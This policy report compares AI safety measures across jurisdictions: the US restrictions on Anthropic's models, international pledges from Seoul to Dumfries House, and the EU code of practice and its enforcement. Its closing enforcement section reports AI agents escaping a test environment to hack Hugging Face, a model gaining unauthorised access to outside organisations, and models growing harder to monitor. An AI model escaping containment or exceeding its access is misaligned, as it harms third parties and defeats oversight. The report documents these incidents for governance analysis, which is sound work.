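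A measure meant to help defenders get ahead of attackers thus gave American defenders a head start over European ones. The order probably caused much of the delay, though Anthropic had also been slower than its main rival, OpenAI, to approach the EU. The privacy association IAPP reported that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same.

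*The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that European politicians called for European AI models after the order. If Europe develops them, standards could split further, because more developers would answer mainly to their own governments.

### Reports, incidents and pauses

A developer only has to write a public report once for anyone in the world to be able to read it. Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies would offer documentation they had produced for Europe everywhere, since some customers would value it and few would object. A company can still write separate documents for particular laws, as Anthropic has done for a California law, but it can't easily hide how the documents differ.

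Incident reports go to one authority at a time, so a company can easily tell one government more than another. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter from the American commerce secretary listing what Anthropic had agreed to before he lifted the restrictions. One condition was that Anthropic report malicious activity to the American government. The agreement gave other governments no right to these reports, and outsiders may never learn what they contain.

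A decision to stop training applies everywhere, because a single training run produces the model for every market. But a company can stop selling the model in just one country if it can tell which customers the decision covers.

### Whether frameworks apply identically everywhere

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, writes that developers' safety policies "apply identically across all jurisdictions regardless of local governance preferences". He criticizes this because local governments have no say. He seems right that the policies are uniform. A developer trains one model, tests it once and sells it in many countries, so its thresholds and test results are the same in all of them.

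Rost bases the statement on METR's comparison of published policies, which is evidence of what companies promise. In practice, the argument holds well for data filtering, capability tests and training decisions, because a regional version of these would be expensive or pointless. The argument also fits Fable's new filter.

Access to Mythos differed between countries, even though the model was the same everywhere. A uniform framework therefore doesn't guarantee uniform treatment, especially when a government intervenes.

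### Models and features withheld from Europe

Most regional differences that users notice have little to do with severe risks. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reported that companies had delayed or blocked 11% of advanced language model releases in Europe compared with the United States, because of data protection rules, according to the study.

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, on privacy grounds, to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about a month. To return, it added an age check for new users in Italy and a form that people across the EU could use to object to the use of their data for training. The order also led OpenAI to let users worldwide turn off their chat history.

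Apple's dispute with the EU is about competition. Mayo (2026) reported in *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU* that Apple is withholding its new Siri from iPhones in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act. The company objects to giving rival assistants the same access to the phone that its own assistant has. By October, the dispute had also kept Apple's new HomeView device off the European market, according to AppleInsider's *Europe's clashing with Apple means no HomeView for the EU* (2026).

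Gemini Spark is a Google agent that can use a person's saved passwords and logged-in accounts to do tasks online. In July 2026 it became available in more than 160 countries, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria (Constantin, 2026, *Google adds three features to its AI plans*). Google has not explained why it left these places out. EU law can't be the whole explanation, since it doesn't apply in Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria. Giving an agent someone's passwords raises safety questions, but there is no evidence that these were Google's reason.

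Copyright law can affect either the service or the model. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in nine German songs by reproducing the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers and by storing them in its models. OpenAI could keep the lyrics out of answers in Germany with a local filter. Removing the lyrics from a model would change the model for users everywhere, unless OpenAI kept a separate version for Germany.

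China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They do not apply to a service that a Chinese company offers only abroad. Much of what the rules require is censorship, but the accompanying technical standard also covers discrimination and privacy, so a Chinese developer's "safety" tests may measure several different things.

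The restrictions on Fable and Mythos are the clearest example here of regions differing over severe risk, and they came from the United States rather than the EU.

### How the forecast has held up

Siegmann and Anderljung were right that the final AI Act might cover general-purpose models. They also warned that companies might build for other markets first and take on the cost of European compliance later, which fits many of the delays. They suggested that the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act could affect how large companies deploy AI in Europe more than the AI Act would, and Siri is a good example of this.

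Their expectation that the United States would not regulate more strictly than the EU has held up less well. They thought this made a "Washington Effect" unlikely, but the June 2026 order affected users in every country. Although it was a single intervention rather than a lasting body of law, it had the kind of worldwide effect they had expected from the EU.

China's content rules and the American order also contradict their formula's assumption that a product that met EU rules would satisfy every other government.

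They left open whether developers could comply by changing a finished model. Fable and Mythos offer a partial answer, since they show that filters can turn one model into two very different products. Where a filter is enough to satisfy a law, avoiding the cost of a second version gives a company little reason to apply that law worldwide.

### Open-weight models

All of this assumes the developer controls the model. Anthropic announced the suspension the same day it received the American order. A developer that has published its weights can't suspend the model, because other people already have copies.

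Filters and account checks run on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Safety training comes with the weights, but users can undo it. In 2023 researchers removed most of the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Removing dangerous text from the training data gives longer-lasting protection. Researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that models trained without text on biological threats resisted extensive attempts to teach them the subject afterwards. The models could still use such information if someone included it in a request.

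Developers can exclude a region in a model's licence. Meta's licence for the image-reading models in Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, although Europeans could use products that others had built with the models. Meta was mainly concerned about whether it could train on Europeans' data, so this was again about privacy. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan video model excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Such terms may protect a company in court, but they don't stop people in those places from downloading the models.

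Publishing a model's weights affects every country, even when only one country's law permits it. A stricter government can regulate companies that offer the model on its territory, but it can't make the downloaded copies safer. It would have to influence the developer before release, through rules on training data or testing, or by persuading the developer not to publish the weights.

Open models also limit what a government gains by restricting a hosted one. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could produce the same attack demonstration that Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable. Moonshot has published the weights of models in this series, and no American order can recall them. The demonstration was minor, and Mythos can do much more, but the think tank CEPS (2026) discusses a gap of only about six months before open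 models match a restricted capability. CEPS also considers whether reputation and access to the European market might lead open-weight developers to adopt common norms for release. That seems most likely for developers that also want to sell services in Europe.

The table compares the measures by cost and by how much outsiders can see. Several measures that are hardest to vary by country are also hard to observe, so a developer's claim to follow one worldwide standard is often most plausible for measures that outsiders can't check.

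| Measure | Where the cost falls | Can it differ by country? | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Once per model | Only with a second model | Little beyond what the developer publishes |
| Safety training | Once per version | Yes, at moderate cost | Users can test refusals |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Once per model | Little reason to, though governments' access can differ | Published results |
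| Security of weights | Each site with a copy | Yes, but the weakest site exposes the model | Very little |
| Limits on internal use | Each company or office | Yes, by workplace or nationality | Very little |
| Filters on a hosted service | Mostly once per filter | Easily | Users in each country can test them |
| Account checks | Each market | Easily by location, with difficulty by nationality | Users encounter them |
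| Staged release | Each group of customers | Easily | Partly, through announcements and officials |
| Public reports | Once per report | Yes, but anyone can compare them | Everything in the report |
| Incident reports | Each authority | Easily | Little unless the authority publishes them |
| Pause in training | Once per model | No | Little unless the developer announces it |
| Pause in sales | Each market | Easily by location, with difficulty by nationality | Customers notice at once |
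| Publication of weights | Once per model | No, except on paper | Anyone can download and test the model |

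## International pledges from Seoul in 2024 to Dumfries House in 2026

When companies from several countries agree to the same pledge, later differences between them come from how they interpret it and carry it out. Developers from six countries have agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies first signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a framework that outsiders could compare with the others. Researchers have compared these frameworks closely, but they know much less about what happened inside the companies.

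### What the companies promised in Seoul

Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Companies also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

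The pledge's one firm deadline was for companies to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Companies chose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments where appropriate, so the pledge allowed for national differences from the start. It did not assign anyone to check compliance.

Four companies joined later. The table, based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows which companies had published a framework by December 2025. It counts London-based Google DeepMind under its American owner.

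| Home country | First signatories | Joined later | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA | 9 of 11 |
| China | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 01.AI, MiniMax | 0 of 3 |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung | None | 1 of 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | None | 1 of 2 |
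| Canada | Cohere | None | 1 of 1 |
| France | Mistral AI | None | 0 of 1 |

METR listed IBM and Samsung separately because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Z.ai still had not published a framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies.

Follow-through on the same promise differed by region. Of the 12 North American signatories, 10 published a framework, compared with 2 of the 8 others.

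The pledge probably still helped the practice spread. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before Seoul, but the other nine companies did so afterwards. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs within days of the Paris summit, which suggests the deadline mattered. xAI met the deadline with a draft that covered only future models. It promised a final version within three months but took six months to publish it.

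### What the frameworks have in common

METR looked for nine elements in the 12 frameworks. All 12 described deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a process for updating the framework, and 11 covered the security of model weights. Fewer made promises that could require a company to give up a product. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

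Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had all three. So on a strict reading of the Seoul text, 6 of the 20 signatories had put its central promise into a framework. If a condition for halting either development or deployment is enough, the number rises to 9. These counts show whether a framework contains an element but do not measure how demanding it is.

The frameworks agree to some extent on which dangers matter. Most cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and some set similar thresholds for them. G42, in the United Arab Emirates, watches for a model that could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon. OpenAI's threshold refers to novices with a basic technical background, and one of Anthropic's refers to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Some of the similarity may come from METR, which publishes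 sample frameworks and offers to advise companies.

The exceptions don't follow national borders. Cohere's framework concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. NVIDIA's also emphasises risks specific to particular uses, although the company is American. In the versions METR compared, Naver's framework covered loss of control over AI and Meta's did not.

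### How much the frameworks commit companies to

The nonprofit SaferAI examined the same 12 companies' frameworks in more detail. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored each one against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

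The scores are low, measured against a high standard. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and the researchers accept that a young industry may naturally score badly. But they also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice among its peers on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The same figure is useful for judging convergence, because companies that had settled on one standard would gain almost nothing by copying the best of their rivals' practices. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best available practices added up to 75%. Companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, so a lack of technical knowledge is a poor excuse for the gap.

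Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because thresholds often used words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure them. For loss of control, companies tended to describe research they hoped to do. Independent oversight was also rare. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling an executive risk officer.

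Stelling and colleagues found that phrases such as "may consider" often qualified important steps, including pausing development. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had broken such a promise. The same difficulty arose with Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its first safety report on the model only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The Seoul text requires openness but sets no deadline for it after a release.

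### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House secured an earlier pledge from 16 companies, all American except Cohere and the British company Stability AI. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024.

The companies made eight commitments, which included testing models with red teams, protecting unreleased weights, marking AI-generated content and reporting publicly on what models can do. At first, the commitments applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then available. When the second group joined, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. They said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force.

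*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, a gap of 70 percentage points between two companies headquartered in California, under the same state and federal governments. Earlier signatories tended to score higher, and Apple had signed only five months before the evidence cutoff, which may explain part of its low score.

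Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. Some of the eleven mostly don't develop models, so the commitment was a poor fit for them. Others may have good security but prefer not to publish details that could help thieves.

All the scores measure disclosure more than conduct. The researchers used only what companies had published about themselves and gave a zero when they found no adequate evidence. The companies had never promised to publish such evidence, except on public reporting. Stelling and colleagues likewise scored written promises, and warn that these may not reflect what companies do.

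### Company and country in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is broader. It uses 37 indicators in six areas, and some of the indicators draw on tests of the models. Seven reviewers read the evidence for the areas they knew best and gave letter grades on a fixed scale, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. The institute then averaged their grades.

| Company | Home country | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
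|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States (owner) | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D− | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D− | D− | C− |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
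| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The American companies averaged 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, but the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice as large as the gap between those averages. By a rough calculation from the overall scores, 53% of the variance is between home countries and 47% is between companies from the same country. The 53% probably overstates the importance of the country, because sorting nine companies at random into groups of five, three and one would put 25% of the variance between the groups on average. The index covers too few companies to show whether the country or the company matters more.

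Whether companies split by country also seems to depend on what is measured. On safety frameworks, every American company scored higher than every company from elsewhere. On current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, both Chinese, scored higher than Meta and xAI. The current harms score relies heavily on safety benchmarks, though it also covers privacy, past incidents and military use. Publishing a framework looks like a largely American practice, while differences in model behavior are much less closely tied to country.

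Mistral finished below all three Chinese companies, even though it is based in the region with the most comprehensive AI law. As a partial explanation, the Future of Life Institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect regulation in China rather than their own leadership on safety. If so, Chinese regulation raised those companies' scores, but European law had no comparable effect on Mistral's. One company is too few to judge European developers in general.

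Mistral also did not answer the institute's survey, nor did Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or xAI. These four are among the five lowest-scoring companies. A company may lose marks for not answering even if its practices are sound, and the institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also couldn't verify individual companies' claims.

The Future of Life Institute, which produces the index, campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, and in October 2025 organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Endorsing that statement is one of the ten indicators under information sharing, and answering the institute's survey is another. The institute also chose the reviewers, looking for expertise and no conflicts of interest. Several are prominent advocates of stricter regulation, so the generally low grades may partly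 reflect their views. Those views have less effect on how the companies rank against each other, unless the reviewers applied them unevenly.

The institute did try to avoid a bias against Chinese companies. One reviewer, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing, and all the reviewers received an explanation of Chinese regulation, because companies in China rely less on the kind of public documents that American companies produce.

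### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In October 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 published the Hiroshima code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using internal and independent external tests. They should also not develop or deploy systems that pose unacceptable risks, but the code sets no threshold for what counts as unacceptable.

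In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting system for the code. Companies answer a standard set of questions, and the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Meta or xAI.

Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank also reported. No Japanese company had signed the Seoul commitments, although two Korean companies had. Companies may be more willing to join a pledge that their own government promotes. If so, each new initiative will attract a somewhat different group.

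When a company answers the same questions repeatedly, it is easier to see whether it is doing more or less than before. The Seoul commitments had no equivalent, so researchers had to build their own comparisons from documents of very different lengths and structures. The code still doesn't oblige a company that accurately reports weak practices to improve them.

### New Delhi and Dumfries House

At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, American and Indian developers endorsed new commitments to share anonymised findings on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in different languages and cultural settings. Both could be useful, but neither covers what a company should do about a dangerous model.

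The Dumfries House Principles followed on 4 December 2026. King Charles III had met AI leaders at his Scottish estate in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions of international affairs, developed the text with them in confidential talks. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says participants from Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed.

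It is unclear whether any company formally signed. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, refers to "signatories", citing the BBC. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the five-page document doesn't list any signatories. The foundation mentions only contributors and quotes OpenAI as welcoming the principles. If no company signed, critics will find it harder to accuse one of breaking its word.

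The ten principles, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, are broad. They include calls for AI that benefits both humans and nature, for care in building the most advanced systems, and for developers to design safety, honesty and transparency into their models. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), the document also includes a call for developers to address "potential existential risks".

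Some of the rules are firmer. Faisal reports that decisions to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or freedom, must stay with a human. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) adds that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions, in areas such as health and justice. The Seoul commitments contained nothing like this. But these rules concern how people use AI, and a government or hospital could break them without the developer knowing.

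The comparison is much less favourable on severe risks from the models themselves. None of these accounts mentions a threshold, a deadline or a point at which a developer must stop.

| Pledge | Thresholds for severe risk | Deadline | Duty to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | None | None | None |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | None | None in the code; reporting rounds from 2025 | General statement against unacceptable systems |
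| Seoul, 2024 | Each company sets its own | Framework by February 2025 | Yes, if risks can't be kept below the thresholds |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | None | None |
| Dumfries House, 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported |

On these three points, the international pledges became stronger from 2023 to 2024 and weaker afterwards. The comparison is a little unfair because the Dumfries House principles were not intended as a safety standard. In The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values. Specific duties may also have moved elsewhere. LaCasse reports, for example, that developers have agreed dates with the White House for carrying out parts of a commitment they made in September 2026.

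But a promise like Seoul's would also have been harder to obtain by then. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. A company that no longer makes such a promise in its own framework is unlikely to make it in an international pledge.

The lack of compliance checks has changed least. According to the study of the White House commitments, their design left the public without information on whether companies kept them. The study recommended measures such as a progress report after six months. Thesis9 notes that no body checks compliance with the Dumfries House Principles either. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who reviews for the AI Safety Index, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies can't go on acting as though they alone decide what happens.

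The principles may also reach fewer countries. Seven of the 20 Seoul signatories came from China, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates. The six companies that the Ditchley Foundation named all belong to American groups, although it said other major technology companies also took part. Chinese developers have signed safety commitments at home.

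## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

No authority checks whether companies keep the promises they made in Seoul. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, but it describes one way to meet duties that the EU's AI Act imposes on companies whether they sign or not. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that don't meet those duties. Most leading American developers have signed the code, although their own safety frameworks already included many of its measures.

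### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. One part covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many tasks. A company that offers one in the EU, wherever it is based, must document the model, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. The company must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations.

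The Act contains little detail on how to do any of this, so Article 56 provides for a code of practice that fills in the detail. The European Parliament's research service describes the code as non-binding guidance on how companies can meet their obligations (EPRS, 2025). The Commission appointed independent experts to write it. They consulted AI companies and civil society, missed the May 2025 deadline and finished in July. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is limited to models with systemic risk.

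### What the safety chapter requires

Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, a company that signs must first write a safety framework and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. For each risk, the framework defines tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and sets out the safeguards required at each tier. The company must also estimate when its models will reach the next tier and review the framework at least once a year.

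Before releasing a model, the company must examine four specified risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The company must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it works out how harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates the harm's likelihood and severity. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin. Suppose one tier covers models that can help a novice make a dangerous virus, and a new model scores just below it. Tests can miss abilities, so the company may have to treat the model as if it had reached that tier.

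A company may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or hold back the model, and assess it again. As in the Seoul commitments, each company decides what level of risk is acceptable, but under the code it has to justify that decision to a regulator.

A company puts the justification in a model report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The report includes the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the known limits of the safeguards. For its most capable models, the company must usually update the report every six months.

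Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. The evaluators can't depend on the company financially, which should reduce the leniency that Toffel and colleagues found when factories paid their own auditors, but the company still chooses them. After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access, including to a version with as few safeguards as possible, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

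Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

### What the code took from companies

Much of this was familiar to the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had tied safeguards to capability levels in 2023, before the AI Act was final. The table compares the code with what at least some developers were already doing or had promised.

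| Requirement | Earlier company practice | What the code added |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one before the Seoul summit | An unredacted copy for the regulator and a yearly review |
| Risk tiers | Anthropic and OpenAI used capability levels from 2023 | Measurable tiers for all four specified risks, with a safety margin |
| Model report | Developers published system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards | A justification for accepting the risk, sample outputs and regular updates |
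| Outside evaluation | Some developers invited outside experts to test models | Outside tests as the default, with protection for evaluators |
| Security of weights | Signatories of the White House commitments promised to protect unreleased weights | A minimum level of attacker to defend against |
| Incident reports | No common deadlines | First reports within 2 to 15 days |

The drafters very likely borrowed from the companies, since the companies' practice came first and the code closely resembles it. The chairs who led the drafting also said that they had used feedback from providers, the Act's term for companies that offer models. A voluntary practice from California thus became part of the EU's guidance on its own law, and European officials can now ask American companies whether they follow it.

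Company practice can also change what the code requires. Its glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as the best methods at any given time. If all the leading developers dropped a test, they could argue that it was no longer best practice. The code partly protects against this because many of its requirements refer to the "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice and which includes outside research.

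A company need not follow the code's security rules for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But a developer in China or the United States can reduce other companies' security obligations under the code by publishing the weights of a strong model.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 companies, according to Kroet (2025). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the Commission, listed 21 full signatories on 9 September 2026.

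| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters, and also the Seoul commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Signed all three chapters, but not the Seoul commitments | Aleph Alpha, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
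| Publicly refused | Meta |

Eight of the 28 full signatories that the European Commission named in April, including Accexible and Lawise, were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta was new. None of the eight was a frontier developer, so the change matters little for severe risks. Some of them may not have offered general-purpose models of their own.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, objected to the other chapters. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes it as calling parts of the Act and code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. Google signed everything, but The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that it also warned of unintended consequences from the Act.

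Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. He also argued that it would hold back advanced AI models in Europe and hurt European companies that build on them, Euronews (2025) reported. Meta did sign a separate European code on marking AI-generated content in July 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

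The code has a narrower geographical reach than the Seoul pledge. Of the 20 Seoul signatories, eight have signed the code in full and xAI has signed it in part. None of the seven from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates has signed. Some of these seven may not sell models in the EU, or may not have one powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply. A government that wants these companies to follow the same standard can't rely on the code alone.

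### What a refusal changes

Meta has the same duties under the AI Act as Google, but it loses a convenient way of showing that it meets them. The Commission and the EU's member states have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. xAI has to find other ways to show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

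Companies that have not signed must report how they intend to comply, according to the European Commission's guidance. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that they may also receive more requests for information and for access to test their models. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when setting fines, so signing may reduce them.

Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, according to the code's text as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. A signatory could do everything in the code and still face a challenge. This gives companies less security than a formal certificate would, but it avoids one weakness of ISO 14001, whose certificates customers could mistake for proof of good practice.

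A company can also comply without the public learning much. It must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral, for example, signed the code in full but had not published a framework by June 2026. It may have given one to the AI Office, or may have had no model that required one.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). PPC Land reports that developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

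The Commission can now demand information, require safeguards, and evaluate, restrict or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to answer a request for information can itself lead to a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not say which companies had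 received them.

By then the Commission had specific incidents to ask about. That summer, OpenAI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he also raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases.

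In October, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The documents the companies had volunteered were not enough for the AI Office, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

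*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the issue is whether the Act applies to models that escape from testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If an agent ran on an unreleased model, its developer could argue that the exemption applied.

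Signatories of the code have promised to manage risks during development too. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, so it may be unable to punish a broken promise that goes further than the law. Kaplan complained about the same gap between the code and the Act, but his objection was that the code demands too much. If the exemption does cover models that escape during testing, the EU's strongest powers will not apply to some of the incidents that worry it most.

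So far, the reported enforcement has been limited to asking questions. In November, several nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called in an open letter for full enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market if necessary. According to Uuk, they also warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to develop ways to check claims about computing power and test results.

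In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the safety chapter, the drafting chairs recommended increasing the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the AI Act's computing threshold within a few years.

### What changed at the companies

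OpenAI has been the most open about how its practices relate to the code. Its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, presents testing before release, system cards, outside testers and the Preparedness Framework as long-standing practices. OpenAI has an interest in presenting them this way, but the framework does date from 2023, so the code can't have caused it.

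The code probably did prompt a newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the code and a Californian law. It covers the four risks the code specifies: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's own framework had included persuasion in 2023 but dropped it as a separate category in April 2025, three months before the Commission published the code. The legal requirement is the most likely reason that manipulation then returned in a document written for regulators.

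OpenAI kept its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, alongside the European one. The company says the framework remains the foundation and includes practices beyond what the law requires. A company that keeps its legal promises in a separate document can later change its other promises without appearing to break European rules.

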